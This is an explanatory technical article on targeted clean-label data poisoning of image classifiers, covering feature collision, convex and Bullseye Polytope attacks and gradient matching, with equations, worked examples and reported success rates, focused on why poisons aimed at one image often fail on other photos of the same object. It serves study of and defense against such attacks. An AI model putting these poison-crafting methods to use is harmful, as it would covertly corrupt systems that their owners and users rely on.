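# Why data poisoning aimed at one image often fails on other images of the same object, person or class

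## What targeted poisoning is and what counts as success on another image

In targeted data poisoning, an attacker alters a few of a model's training examples so that the trained model errs on one chosen input and works normally on everything else. Research on it deals mostly with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes such as dog, ship or frog. The attacker picks one picture that the classifier will be given after training and a wrong class for it, and the attack succeeds if the classifier assigns the picture to that class. Success doesn't require the classifier to err on other pictures of the same dog or ship, and most experiments don't test whether it does.

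The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced the form of single-image poisoning that most later work on deep networks follows. They altered training images so slightly that a human would still label them correctly, and used them to control how the classifier labeled one specific test image.

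### How a classifier learns

A classifier is first trained and then deployed. To train it, someone collects thousands or millions of images, each labeled with its class. The network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss function measures how far its current answers are from the labels. Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, a computer calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each parameter moved, and then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Every training image contributes its own gradient, so an attacker who alters an image can influence the parameters through ordinary training, without access to the network.

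The layers of most networks divide into two parts. The earlier layers, called the feature extractor, turn an image into a list of numbers, its features. In one experiment by Shafahi and colleagues, the InceptionV3 network produces 2,048 of them. The last layer turns that list into a class. Each image can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, where images with similar features lie close together. The decision boundary is the surface between the region where the last layer outputs "dog" and the region where it outputs "fish". An image changes class only if the boundary or the image's point moves enough to put the point on the other side.

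### Who controls what

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) explains the attack with an example. An attacker wants a security system to pass one particular bag as safe. They can modify a small part of the system's training set, and they do it so subtly that a human inspector sees nothing odd and gives each image its proper label. The victim trains the model on this data, measures a normal accuracy and deploys the system, which works well until it passes the attacker's bag as safe. The picture of the bag is the target image, the altered training images are the poisons, "safe" is the poison class, and the share of the training set that the attacker may alter is the poison budget.

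Attackers are usually limited to small changes in a small share of the training images. Geiping and colleagues usually allow less than 1% of the images to be altered and let each pixel value shift by no more than 16 steps on a scale of 255. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they succeeded with 0.1% of the images and 8 steps. The attacker also leaves the labels alone. This is called clean-label poisoning, because every altered image still carries the label a human would give it. If attackers could choose the labels, the attack would be trivial, since they could add the target image to the training set under the wrong one. Leaving the labels alone also means that the attacker needs no inside help and can put the poisons on the web for a data-collecting program to find. Researchers have sometimes used the term "clean" loosely. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild,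 Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) re-created the original tests of several methods, and one of the resulting poisons was an image of a cat that was no longer recognisable as a cat.

Studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Shafahi and colleagues assume the attacker knows the network and its parameters but not the training data. Geiping and colleagues assume the attacker knows the network's design but not its random starting values or the order of the training images. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume the attacker knows the clean training data, the network's design and the training recipe, reasoning that a defender should measure the strongest threat.

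In all of these versions the attacker cannot touch the test image. Shafahi and colleagues give two cases. A face recognition system may stand at a staffed security desk, where nobody gets to wear odd glasses or hold up a doctored photo. And a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email cannot rewrite the competitor's email. This restriction separates targeted poisoning from its best-known relatives:

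| Attack | Changes training data | Changes the test image | Images that go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Yes | No | Many, across all classes |
| Adversarial example | No | Yes | The altered image |
| Backdoor | Yes | Yes, by adding a trigger | Any image with the trigger |
| Targeted poisoning | Yes | No | The target image |

Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, lowers accuracy in general, so routine testing usually exposes it. Targeted poisoning barely changes overall accuracy, which fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5% in the dog-and-fish experiment of Shafahi and colleagues. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the network to associate a pattern, the backdoor trigger, with the poison class, and later adds the same pattern to any image the attacker wants misclassified. A targeted attack has no shared pattern, so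 any effect it has on other images must come from their resemblance to the target image.

### One problem inside another

Written down, the attack is an optimisation problem with a second one inside it. The inner problem is ordinary training: the victim looks for parameters that fit the training data, poisons included. In the outer problem the attacker looks for small changes to the training images such that the resulting model gives the target image the poison class. In the notation of Geiping and colleagues, for a single target image:

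$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^{t},\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{such that}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

*F* is the network, θ its parameters and 𝓛 the loss. The *N* training images are *x*ᵢ, with labels *y*ᵢ. Δᵢ is the change to image *i*, which is zero for every image except the poisons and never larger than the permitted pixel shift. The target image is *x*ᵗ and the poison class is *y*ᵃᵈᵛ. The part before "such that" measures how far the trained model is from giving the target image the poison class, and the part after it describes the victim's training.

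Solving this directly is infeasible for deep networks, because every trial change to a pixel alters the outcome of an entire training run. Even an approximation can take a lot of computation, which Geiping and colleagues put at the equivalent of 8,893 passes through the training data for MetaPoison, an earlier method. Methods that need less computation optimize a substitute objective. Feature collision crafts a poison whose features nearly match those of the target image, and gradient matching crafts poisons whose training gradient resembles the gradient that would train the model to mislabel the target image.

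The luggage example concerns a bag, but the formula includes only one picture of it. Geiping and colleagues define the problem for any number of target images, then set the number to one, though they note that their method does not require this. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) changes the outer problem by replacing the loss on one image with the average loss over all the ways a given object might look in the real world, only a few of which the attacker has seen.

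The usual definitions treat effects on other images as unwanted. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes targeted attacks as forcing chosen outputs on selected inputs while leaving other predictions unchanged, and Xu and colleagues define the goal in much the same way. Read literally, these definitions class it as a side effect if the poison also changes the prediction for the next photograph of the bag, though the smuggler would consider that a success.

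### A ladder of nearness

"Another image" can mean several things, and a result about one of them may not hold for the next. In rough order of distance from the target image:

1. The identical image file, pixel for pixel.
2. Another view of the same object, such as the same car from a different angle or in different light.
3. Another photo of the same person.
4. Another member of a subgroup, such as a second bird of the same species.
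5. Any member of the class, such as any bird at all.

The rungs are ordered by what a person would say the images have in common. A network's features need not follow that order. In feature space, the back of a car may be further from the front of the same car than from the back of a different car. Computer edits such as mirroring or cropping fall between the first and second rungs, since they change the pixels without a new photograph. They are a poor substitute for new photographs. Chen and colleagues added edited copies of the known target images while crafting poisons, and this did not help the attack work on unseen views of the object.

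Carry-over is success on images that the attacker did not use to craft the poison. To measure it, Chen and colleagues gave the attacker 10 photos of each car and tested on the rest of the roughly 100 available. The test must also rule out mistakes that an unpoisoned model would make. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) reports that when clean models misclassified a photo of a car, they most often labelled it a ship. The researchers therefore made "frog" the poison class and kept only the 14 of 20 cars that the clean models recognised more than 90% of the time. Finally, the model must assign the tested image to the poison class. Shafahi and colleagues count an attack as failed if the target image ends up in some third class, and Xu and colleagues also require the poison class. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the tested image is assigned to that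 class.

Standard evaluations test an attack only on the image it was designed for. The benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, which later studies use to compare methods, picks a target image at random, crafts poisons for it, trains the model and checks the answer on that same file. Xu and colleagues still score attacks this way. In one experiment, they ran 900 attacks on pictures of planes, pairing 100 target images with nine poison classes, and judged each attack by a single picture. Part of the reason is the data. Most of this work uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, and Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that nobody can go back and take a second photograph of the objects in it. Shafahi and colleagues open with the prospect of changing a chosen person's identity in a face recognition system, which would require the attack to work on different photographs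 of that person, but their experiments score single pictures of dogs, fish, birds and planes.

### Why the first rung is not enough

A camera can capture different images of the same scene even when nothing moves. In *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022) pointed fixed cameras at a motionless table-top scene of model cars and people, lit it with a flicker-free lamp, and took frames without video compression. The number of objects that a widely used detector found correctly still changed by as much as 8.7% of the true total from one frame to the next. A network always gives the same result for the same frame, so the difference had to come from the pixels. The researchers traced it to the camera, which keeps adjusting its exposure and amplification to make the video pleasant to watch.

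Such differences also cause classifiers to make mistakes. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) assembled two collections containing a total of 3,139 sets of video frames that human experts judged to look alike. Across a range of classifiers, the small natural changes between frames lowered accuracy by a median of 16 points on one collection and 10 on the other.

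Neither study tested poisoning, so neither measures how often it fails. But they rule out the situation the standard test assumes, at least for any system that captures its own images. However carefully the smuggler photographs the bag at home, the scanner will produce a file that did not exist when they crafted the poisons. The first rung is realistic only where the system receives a stored file that the attacker already has and somebody else submits, such as a published photo that a content filter will later check.

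### Two meanings of "transfer"

Papers on poisoning often report "transferability", which can mean two different things. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), it means cross-model transfer, in which poisons crafted on networks the attacker owns also work on a victim's network that the attacker has never seen, with the same target image. Aghakhani and colleagues use the word mostly in this sense but also, within the same paper, for carry-over, which is success on unseen photos of the target object. Chen and colleagues distinguish the two by calling the first "cross-model transferability".

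The two can come apart completely. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of trials when the attacker knew the victim's feature extractor, and in 8.5% when the victim used a different one. All of those trials tested the identical image file. The drop is large, and it contains no information about other photographs. A paper with "improved transferability" in its title may have nothing to report above the first rung. (Transfer learning, a third use of the word, means reusing a network trained on one task for another, and has nothing to do with attacks.)

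### Frozen features or a whole network

A poison's effect on other images also depends on how much of the network the victim trains. In frozen-feature training, also called linear transfer learning, the victim keeps an existing feature extractor unchanged and trains only the final layer on the new data. In end-to-end training, the victim trains all the layers, starting either from an existing network or from random values (training "from scratch").

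Success rates depend on how the network is trained, even when the attack is tested only on the image it was aimed at. Bullseye Polytope's 85% comes from frozen-feature training. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, with the same 1% of the data poisoned, its success rate averaged 2.3% over three network designs, while gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues built for training from scratch, reached 26%. The ranking reversed on TinyImageNet, a larger set with 200 classes, where Bullseye Polytope reached 44% from scratch and gradient matching 32%, though over only 25 trials each.

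Under frozen-feature training, every photograph of the bag keeps the features it had before the attack. Only the decision boundary moves, so whether a second photograph changes class depends on where its features already lay. End-to-end training also changes the features of the poisons, the target image and every other view of the bag. Features measured beforehand on a clean network can then be a poor guide to which photographs will be assigned to the poison class along with the target image.

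## How a poison moves the boundary when the features are fixed

Under frozen-feature training, the effect of a targeted attack can be calculated from the features and the final layer's weights. The final layer multiplies each of an image's features by a weight and adds up the results. (Most final layers also add a constant, which the calculations below leave out.) With two classes, a single score is enough, and the image's class depends on whether that score is positive or negative. The decision boundary is the set of points that score zero. A second photograph of the target object changes class only if the weights learned from the poisoned data reverse the sign of its score.

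### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues craft a poison by searching for the image that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$p=\arg\min_{x}\ \|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

Here *f* is the feature extractor, *t* is the target image and *b* is the base image, an ordinary picture from the poison class. If the attacker wants the model to label a certain fish as a dog, *t* is the picture of the fish and *b* is a picture of a dog. The first term is the squared distance between the features of the candidate image *x* and those of *t*. The second is the squared distance between the pixels of *x* and those of *b*, which keeps the poison looking like a dog. β sets the relative weight of the two terms. Both can be small at once because a deep network is much more sensitive to some changes in its input than to others, so a small, well-chosen change to the pixels can move the features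 a long way.

The finished poison looks like a dog and lies among the fish in feature space. A clean model would call it a fish. Since it carries the label "dog", training lowers the loss by moving the boundary until the poison is on the dog side. The target image is not in the training set, and nothing in the training pushes it directly. It changes class because a linear layer cannot give very different scores to two nearly identical lists of features. If *w* stands for the weights, the two scores can differ by no more than

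$$|w\cdot f(p)-w\cdot f(t)|\ \le\ \|w\|\,\|f(p)-f(t)\|$$

so if the poison's score is farther below zero than this limit, the target's score is below zero too.

The same inequality holds for any other photograph *z* in place of *t*, so any image close enough to the poison in feature space also changes class. But the attacker has made that distance small only for the target. Shafahi and colleagues ended the search when the poison came within 3 units of the target or after a fixed number of steps. They based the 3-unit threshold on the smallest distance between any two of their training images. A second photograph of the same fish would be that close to the poison only by chance.

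### One poison for each of 1,099 targets

The main test of feature collision used the InceptionV3 feature extractor and 900 training photographs each of dogs and fish. For each of 1,099 test images, Shafahi and colleagues crafted one poison, trained the final layer from scratch on the 1,800 photographs plus the poison, and checked how the model classified the target image. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, compared with 57% for an earlier method on the same task. The poisoned models' median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%.

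The researchers measured how far the boundary turned by computing the angle between the clean model's weights and each poisoned model's weights. The angle averaged 23 degrees, and most of the turn happened during the first pass through the training data. Some of the turn may have come from different random starting weights rather than the poison, unless the models started from the same ones.

Although the boundary turned by 23 degrees, accuracy on the 1,099 test images fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, or about two images, one of which may be the target itself. The worst drop was 0.4 points. If the features of dogs and fish pointed evenly in all directions, a boundary through the origin that turned by 23 degrees would change the class of 23/180 of them, or about 140 test images. A poison might also correct mistakes, so the average could hide some changes, but the clean model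 made only five or six mistakes. A poison could therefore have turned no more than about eight images wrong on average. Either ordinary dogs and fish lay well away from the boundary, or the boundary turned mostly in directions along which their features hardly vary.

This is good evidence that a poison aimed at one image often fails on other members of the class, since a single poison changed how its target was classified and left nearly all the other dogs and fish unaffected. The result doesn't show what happens to other photographs of the target, because the accuracy figure covers assorted animals, not repeated pictures of one.

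### Spare weights

Shafahi and colleagues attribute their perfect success rate to having more trainable weights in the final layer (2,048) than training examples (1,801). Fitting each example to a particular score adds one equation, and 1,801 equations in 2,048 unknowns leave at least 247 degrees of freedom. Training can therefore satisfy the poison's equation along with all the others, provided that the poison's features are not a weighted sum of the clean images' features. In every run, the model did fit all its training images.

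The spare weights also allow the change to stay local. Suppose the poison's features include a component that no clean training image has. Training can then lower the poison's score as far as necessary by changing the weights along that component alone, which leaves the score of every clean training image unchanged. A test image is affected only to the extent that it shares the component.

In the extreme case, clean data have no component in the poison's direction. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a linear model trained with the poison then gives the same output on all clean data as one trained without it. They study backdoors, whose trigger can be an artificial direction, but a target image is an ordinary photograph. Its features overlap with those of other photographs, presumably most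 with those of the same object, so a poison aimed at it will probably change the model's output on some of them too.

The number of weights only partly explains whether a poison succeeds. When Shafahi and colleagues added a third class, cats, to the dogs and fish, one poison still succeeded against all 100 targets tried, although the 2,700 clean images now outnumbered the 2,048 weights belonging to each class. They count the weights of all three classes together, which gives 6,144, and they warn that 100% success is not generally attainable. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, feature collision succeeded in only 22% of trials, even though the attacker knew the extractor and could place 25 poisons. That extractor, ResNet-18, produces 512 features, and the final layer had to fit 2,500 images. The shortage of spare weights is only one possible reason for the lower success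 rate, because the benchmark also limited each pixel to a shift of 8 steps and randomly cropped and mirrored the training images.

### A worked example

An example with three features can show which other images change class. The clean model has weights (1, 0, 0), and a positive score means the true class. The attacker has made the poison collide perfectly with the target image, so both have features (1, 2, 0) and score 1 on the clean model. Training must bring the poison's score down to −1.

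Many sets of weights would do that. The smallest change is a multiple of the poison's own features, because any part of the change at right angles to them would make it larger without affecting the poison's score. The score has to fall by 2, and the squared length of (1, 2, 0) is 5, so the change is −2/5 times (1, 2, 0), or (−0.4, −0.8, 0). The new weights are (0.6, −0.8, 0).

The target scores 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so it changes class as intended. A close view of the same object, with features (1, 1.5, 1), scores 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and also changes class, although the attacker never used it. A farther view, with features (1, 0.5, 1.5), scores 0.2, and another member of the class, with features (1, 0, 2), scores 0.6, so both keep their class. The poison lowered all four scores from 1, but only two fell below zero.

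The same steps give a general rule. Write *s*(*z*) for the score of an image *z* on the clean model, and suppose that training must bring the poison's score down from *s*(*p*) to −*m*. After the smallest change that does so, the new score of *z* is

$$s'(z)=s(z)-\big(s(p)+m\big)\,\frac{f(p)\cdot f(z)}{\|f(p)\|^2}$$

and an image that started with a positive score flips when

$$s(z)\ <\ \big(s(p)+m\big)\,\frac{f(p)\cdot f(z)}{\|f(p)\|^2}$$

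The left side is the image's original safety margin. The fraction on the right measures how much of the poison's feature pattern the image contains. It is 1 for the target and 0 for an image whose features are at right angles to the poison's. In the example, an image flips if its second feature is more than three quarters of its first.

Closeness to the target is therefore only a rough guide to whether a view flips, because only distance along the poison's direction matters. The third feature plays no part in the rule, so a view at (1, 2, 5) flips with a score of −1 even though it is five units from the target. A view at (1, 0.7, 0) is only 1.3 units away but does not quite flip, with a score of 0.04.

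Real training moves the weights in a direction related to that of the smallest change, although it isn't designed to find that change. For a linear layer with two classes, the gradient from one image is a multiple of that image's features, so each step that reduces the loss on the poison moves the weights along the poison's features. Xu and colleagues estimate how hard a target is to poison using its "poisoning distance", the smallest single gradient step that makes a clean model give the target the poison class. On a two-class linear layer, this step runs along the target's features, as in the example.

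### What the clean images prevent

The example left out the rest of the training set. Training also tries to fit the labels of the clean images there, which limits where the boundary can go. Suppose the training set contains a typical member of the class with features (1, 0, 0), and its score has to stay at 1. The first weight then cannot change, and the smallest change that still brings the poison to −1 gives weights (1, −1, 0). Now suppose the training set also contains the close view, correctly labeled, and its score must stay at 1 too. The weights become (1, −1, 1.5). The last row of the table adds a view with the same features as the close view, except that the third has the opposite sign.

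| Image | Features | Clean model | Poison only | Plus a typical member | Plus the close view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (1, 2, 0) | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Close view | (1, 1.5, 1) | 1 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Farther view | (1, 0.5, 1.5) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Class member | (1, 0, 2) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 4 |
| Opposite view | (1, 1.5, −1) | 1 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −2 |

Adding the typical member to the training set moves the rest of the class back toward its original scores but hardly helps the close view. Adding the close view protects it completely and makes the farther view safer, but the target still flips. The opposite view ends up deeper in the poison class than before, because the boundary tilts to keep the close view on the correct side. A clean photograph of the object therefore protects views that differ from the target in the same way the photograph does, but it can expose views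 that differ in the opposite way.

The general rule survives with one substitution. Replace *f*(*p*) by *r*, the part of the poison's features that remains after removing everything that a weighted sum of the clean training features could reproduce:

$$s'(z)=s(z)-\big(s(p)+m\big)\,\frac{r\cdot f(z)}{\|r\|^2}$$

Only the part of the target's features that the training images don't share remains in *r*, and other images flip to the extent that they share that part. Another photograph of the same object probably shares more of it than a random member of the class does, which is a reason to expect less carry-over to the rest of the class than to other images of the object. A larger and more varied training set leaves less of the target's features in *r*. In the last column of the table, three training images determine all three weights, so a fourth image that adds a separate constraint might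 make an exact fit impossible.

These equations are stricter than actual training, which needs each clean image to stay on the correct side with a low loss but not to keep an exact score. Even thousands of clean images can leave room for the boundary to move around a particular image. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest number of training labels an attacker would have to change before some linear classifier could fit the altered labels and also misclassify a chosen test point. They treat each training point as a constraint on the weights and minimize the number of constraints broken. In a collection of thousands of handwritten digits, changing two labels was enough for such a classifier to label one particular 0 as a 4. Changing labels is a different attack from clean-label poisoning, and the calculation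 shows that such a classifier exists, not that a victim's training would find it. But training points constrain the weights in a similar way in both attacks, and here they constrained the classification of that 0 very loosely.

### Surrounding the target

Feature collision requires each poison to match the target in hundreds or thousands of features at once, so the search tends to leave visible traces of the target in the poison. In one test with a fish as the target and pictures of hooks as the base images, a fish tail became visible in one poison and nearly a whole fish in another. The match also tends to fail on a feature extractor that the attacker doesn't have. In 2019, *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* proposed a looser requirement, in which several poisons surround the target and none has to match it.

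The region that a linear layer assigns to a class is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. If the region contains all the poisons, it also contains the solid they enclose, called their convex hull or polytope, so a target inside the polytope must receive the poison class. The paper also proves that if the target is outside the polytope, even slightly, some linear classifier gives the poison class to all the poisons and a different class to the target. A drawing in the paper shows this happening with two poisons that are the target's nearest neighbors. The target lies a little to one side of the line joining them, and the boundary passes through the gap, so being near the poisons does not guarantee that the target receives their class.

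For a single extractor and *k* poisons, the objective is

$$\min_{\{c_j\},\{p_j\}}\ \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\big\|f(t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j f(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f(t)\|^2}\qquad\text{with } c_j\ge 0,\ \sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j=1$$

together with a limit on how far each poison's pixels may shift. The coefficients *c*ⱼ say how much each poison contributes to a weighted average of their features. The attacker adjusts the poisons and the coefficients until that average coincides with the target's features. To prepare for an unknown extractor, the attacker adds up the same expression over several substitute networks, each with its own coefficients.

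*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks* describes the result as relabeling a much larger region of feature space than a collision does, but the guaranteed region is thin. Five poisons enclose a polytope of at most four dimensions, in a space that may have 512 or 2,048, so the features of a second photograph will almost never fall exactly inside it. That photograph can still be misclassified because the boundary lies some distance from the polytope, but this depends on the size of that margin, and the theorem does not guarantee it.

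A year later, Aghakhani and colleagues identified a weakness in this objective. The loss reaches zero as soon as the target crosses into the polytope, so the search stops there and leaves the target just inside the edge. On a slightly different extractor, a small shift is enough to put it outside. Their method, Bullseye Polytope, fixes every coefficient at 1/*k*:

$$\min_{\{p_j\}}\ \frac{\big\|f(t)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f(t)\|^2}$$

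The loss is now zero only when the target lies at the center of the poisons. The attack also no longer has to compute the coefficients, which cut the average time to craft five poisons against 18 substitute networks from 1,002 minutes to 47.

To test whether centering caused the improvement, Aghakhani and colleagues ran nine other versions with fixed but uneven coefficients. Success generally rose as the coefficients became more even, especially on networks the attacker had not used to craft the poisons. The original convex polytope method, which does not fix the coefficients in advance, produced values about as uneven as if only three of the five poisons had counted.

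A second explanation also fits this pattern, and the experiment does not rule it out. Scores are linear, so when the weighted average of the poisons coincides with the target, the target's score is the same weighted average of the poisons' scores. Training does not always fit every poison. In one series of runs with five poisons, the victim models gave the poison class to only 84% of them. If one poison has most of the weight and training fails to fit it, the attack fails, whereas with even weights the other four can outweigh it. This would help explain why centering also matters when the attacker knows the extractor exactly and the features do not shift.

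The choice of attack matters when the extractor is known. In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, the convex polytope attack succeeded in 33% of trials on CIFAR-10, against 85% for Bullseye Polytope. On TinyImageNet, the convex polytope succeeded in 14% of trials, feature collision in 49% and Bullseye Polytope in 100%. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons and 20 trials per setting. Without a defense, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials. Feature collision succeeded in 15% when each pixel could shift by 8 steps, 25% at 16 steps and 35% at 22. This pattern is consistent with tight pixel limits keeping the poisons from reaching the target's features. All these figures measure success on the identical image file that the attack targeted.

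### Frozen foundation models

These objectives date from 2018 to 2020, and their experiments used extractors trained on ImageNet or CIFAR. Today's frozen extractor is more likely to be a foundation model, a large network trained on very broad data. One example is CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions to place matching images and texts close together. A user can adapt CLIP to a new task with a few labeled examples per class, for instance by linear probing, which trains a linear layer on CLIP's fixed features. This has exactly the geometry described above. With perhaps 50 examples and hundreds of features, such a layer has far more spare weights than the dog-and-fish model had.

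Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, describe a classifier designed to resist poisoning. It compares a test image with the examples of each class, discards the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest, so a few poisons cannot change the average much. It also compares the image with the name of the class, which poisoned images cannot alter. They can then calculate the most that a given number of poisons could change each class's score. On one standard dataset, the classifier gave 92% of test images a correct label that no attacker could change by altering three examples, compared with 70% for an earlier method.

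If a second photograph of the target object has a guarantee of this kind, no poison within the limit can flip it, whichever image the attacker was aiming at. A photograph without a guarantee might flip along with the target, or only under a poison made specifically for it, and the calculation can't determine which.

### From geometry to photographs

Geometry can settle the outcome for a second photograph once its features and the poisoned weights are known. Its score is the target's score plus the effect of whatever differs between the two pictures:

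$$w'\cdot f(z)=w'\cdot f(t)+w'\cdot\big(f(z)-f(t)\big)$$

where *w*′ stands for the poisoned weights. In the dog-and-fish test, a typical confidence of 99.6% in the wrong class corresponds to a score of about −5.5. To escape, another photograph of the same fish would need features that raise the score by more than 5.5. Whether a different angle or a passing shadow does that is a fact about the extractor and the fish, and no amount of algebra will supply it. Someone has to take the second photograph, as Aghakhani and colleagues did in effect when they tested Bullseye Polytope on pictures of rotated cars.

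The poisoned weights are also hard to predict. They depend on clean images that the attacker may never have seen and, if the model has more weights than it needs to fit the data, on their random starting values. The geometry is therefore more useful for ranking images by how easily they flip than for predicting a success rate. Photographs with small clean margins that share the target's unusual features should flip first, and typical members of the class should flip last. Even this ranking assumes that the features stay fixed. When the victim trains every layer, training can move a single poison back among the images of its own class.

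## What changes when the whole network is trained

When Shafahi and colleagues let every layer of the network change during training, a single poison image stopped working. They took a small version of AlexNet, an early image network, that had already been trained on CIFAR-10, and trained it further with one poison in the data. The target was an image of an airplane. The poison was an image of a frog, crafted by feature collision so that its features in the clean network closely matched the airplane's. After the further training, the poison's features were again close to those of other frogs, the target's were still close to those of other airplanes, and the decision boundary had hardly moved.

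The poison relies on flaws in the early layers that let a small change in a frog's pixels give it an airplane's features. With frozen layers, training can fit the poison's label only by rotating the decision boundary, as it did by 23 degrees in the dog-and-fish test. When every layer can change, training can correct the flaws instead. The altered frog then gets a frog's features again and loses the resemblance to the airplane that the attack needs, so the airplane's classification does not change.

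*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) reports a similar movement in a backdoor attack that poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 data. The features of the poisoned images moved toward the average for the class they were labeled as. A backdoor can still succeed when this happens, because the trigger makes the test image move as the poisons did. A targeted attack adds no trigger to the test image, so it needs another way to make the target move with the poisons.

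### Fifty poisons with a faint overlay

Shafahi and colleagues solved this by blending a faint copy of the target into each base image before crafting the poison:

$$b\leftarrow\gamma\,t+(1-\gamma)\,b$$

Here *t* is the target, *b* is the base image and γ is the opacity of the overlay, usually 30%. They also made each poison from a different base image. To keep classifying the target as an airplane, the network now had to find features that distinguished it from dozens of varied pictures, each with the target faintly overlaid.

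They ran 30 trials for each number of poisons, up to 70, and attacks succeeded more often as the number rose. With 50 poisons, about 60% of attacks made the network label a bird as a dog. Attacks with a fainter overlay succeeded less often. Attacks meant to make the network label airplanes as frogs succeeded for 53% of random targets and for 70% of the 50 airplanes that the clean network had classified least confidently. Some of the altered frog images looked wrong when compared with the originals.

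For one airplane, the researchers also left out each part of the method in turn: the overlay, the variety of base images and the matching of features. The attack failed every time. Without varied base images, for example, fifty altered copies of the same frog mostly taught the network to ignore the alterations. Because this test used a single target, it doesn't show how much each part contributes on average.

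Even in the attacks with 50 poisons, the final decision boundary rotated by only fractions of a degree. Instead, the target's features moved from the airplane region of feature space to the frog region.

### What a moving target implies for other photographs

Shafahi and colleagues tested only the target, so the effects on other images of the same object or class have to be inferred. If the decision boundary turns, any image in its path can change class. If the boundary stays still, another photograph changes class only if its own features cross it. Those features move only to the extent that the photograph contains details that the retrained layers now associate with frogs. The details came from an overlay of one picture, which shows one outline from one angle against one patch of sky.

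A slightly shifted copy of that picture would probably move too, since networks of this kind apply the same filters across the whole image. A photograph of the same airplane from behind shares much less of the overlay. Most other airplanes probably share even less, and the training set contains thousands of correctly labeled airplanes that keep typical airplane features from moving. The attack should therefore carry over to few other images. It could carry over to more if the network learned something more general from the overlay, such as a plain blue background, which many airplane images would share.

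### One training step, two images

When the features and the boundary can both move, it is easier to follow the loss itself. Suppose the victim takes one training step on a poison *p*. If *g*(*p*) is the poison's gradient and η is the step size, the parameters change from θ to θ − η*g*(*p*). Now take any other image *z* and measure its loss as though its correct label were the poison class. A fall in this loss means that the network has moved toward giving *z* the poison class. If *g*(*z*) is the gradient of this loss, then for a small step

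$$\ell(z;\theta')-\ell(z;\theta)\ \approx\ -\eta\,\langle g(z),g(p)\rangle$$

where θ′ stands for the new parameters. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. The formula holds because *g*(*z*) gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and the step moves each parameter by −η times the matching entry of *g*(*p*).

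This formula applies to the target and its siblings alike. The attack carries over to a sibling if the sibling's gradient also has a large positive inner product with the poison's gradient. That inner product is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so carry-over depends on both direction and length.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) demonstrates the effect with handwritten digits. A single training step on a 4 changed the network's predictions for a 9 more than for a 0, which looks less like a 4, and made the network more likely to classify the 9 as a 4. In the same way, a poison can affect an image that resembles it, even if the attacker did not target that image.

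In the final layer, an image's gradient depends on its features, so the inner product of two images' gradients depends on how well their features align, as it did under frozen-feature training. *Steering Diffusion Models via Class-Contrastive Influence for Few-Shot Medical Classification* (2026) derives that, with two classes and positively aligned features, this inner product is positive when the labels match and negative when they differ. Training on a clean car labeled "car" therefore counteracts any poison that would make the network classify cars as frogs. In a full network, every earlier layer adds its own term to the inner product, so the alignment of the final features alone no longer determines its sign.

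### Gradient matching

Gradient matching imitates the effect of adding the target to the training set under the wrong label. Geiping and colleagues take a network trained on clean data, hold its parameters fixed and compute the gradient *g*ₜ that the mislabeled target would produce. They then alter images of the poison class until the sum of their gradients points in the same direction, by minimizing

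$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta)=1-\frac{\big\langle g_t,\ \sum_{i=1}^{P} g(x_i+\Delta_i)\big\rangle}{\|g_t\|\ \big\|\sum_{i=1}^{P} g(x_i+\Delta_i)\big\|}$$

where *P* is the number of poisons. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The objective is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. It ignores their lengths, which vary too much during training for an attacker to match them throughout. Unlike feature collision, it takes every layer into account.

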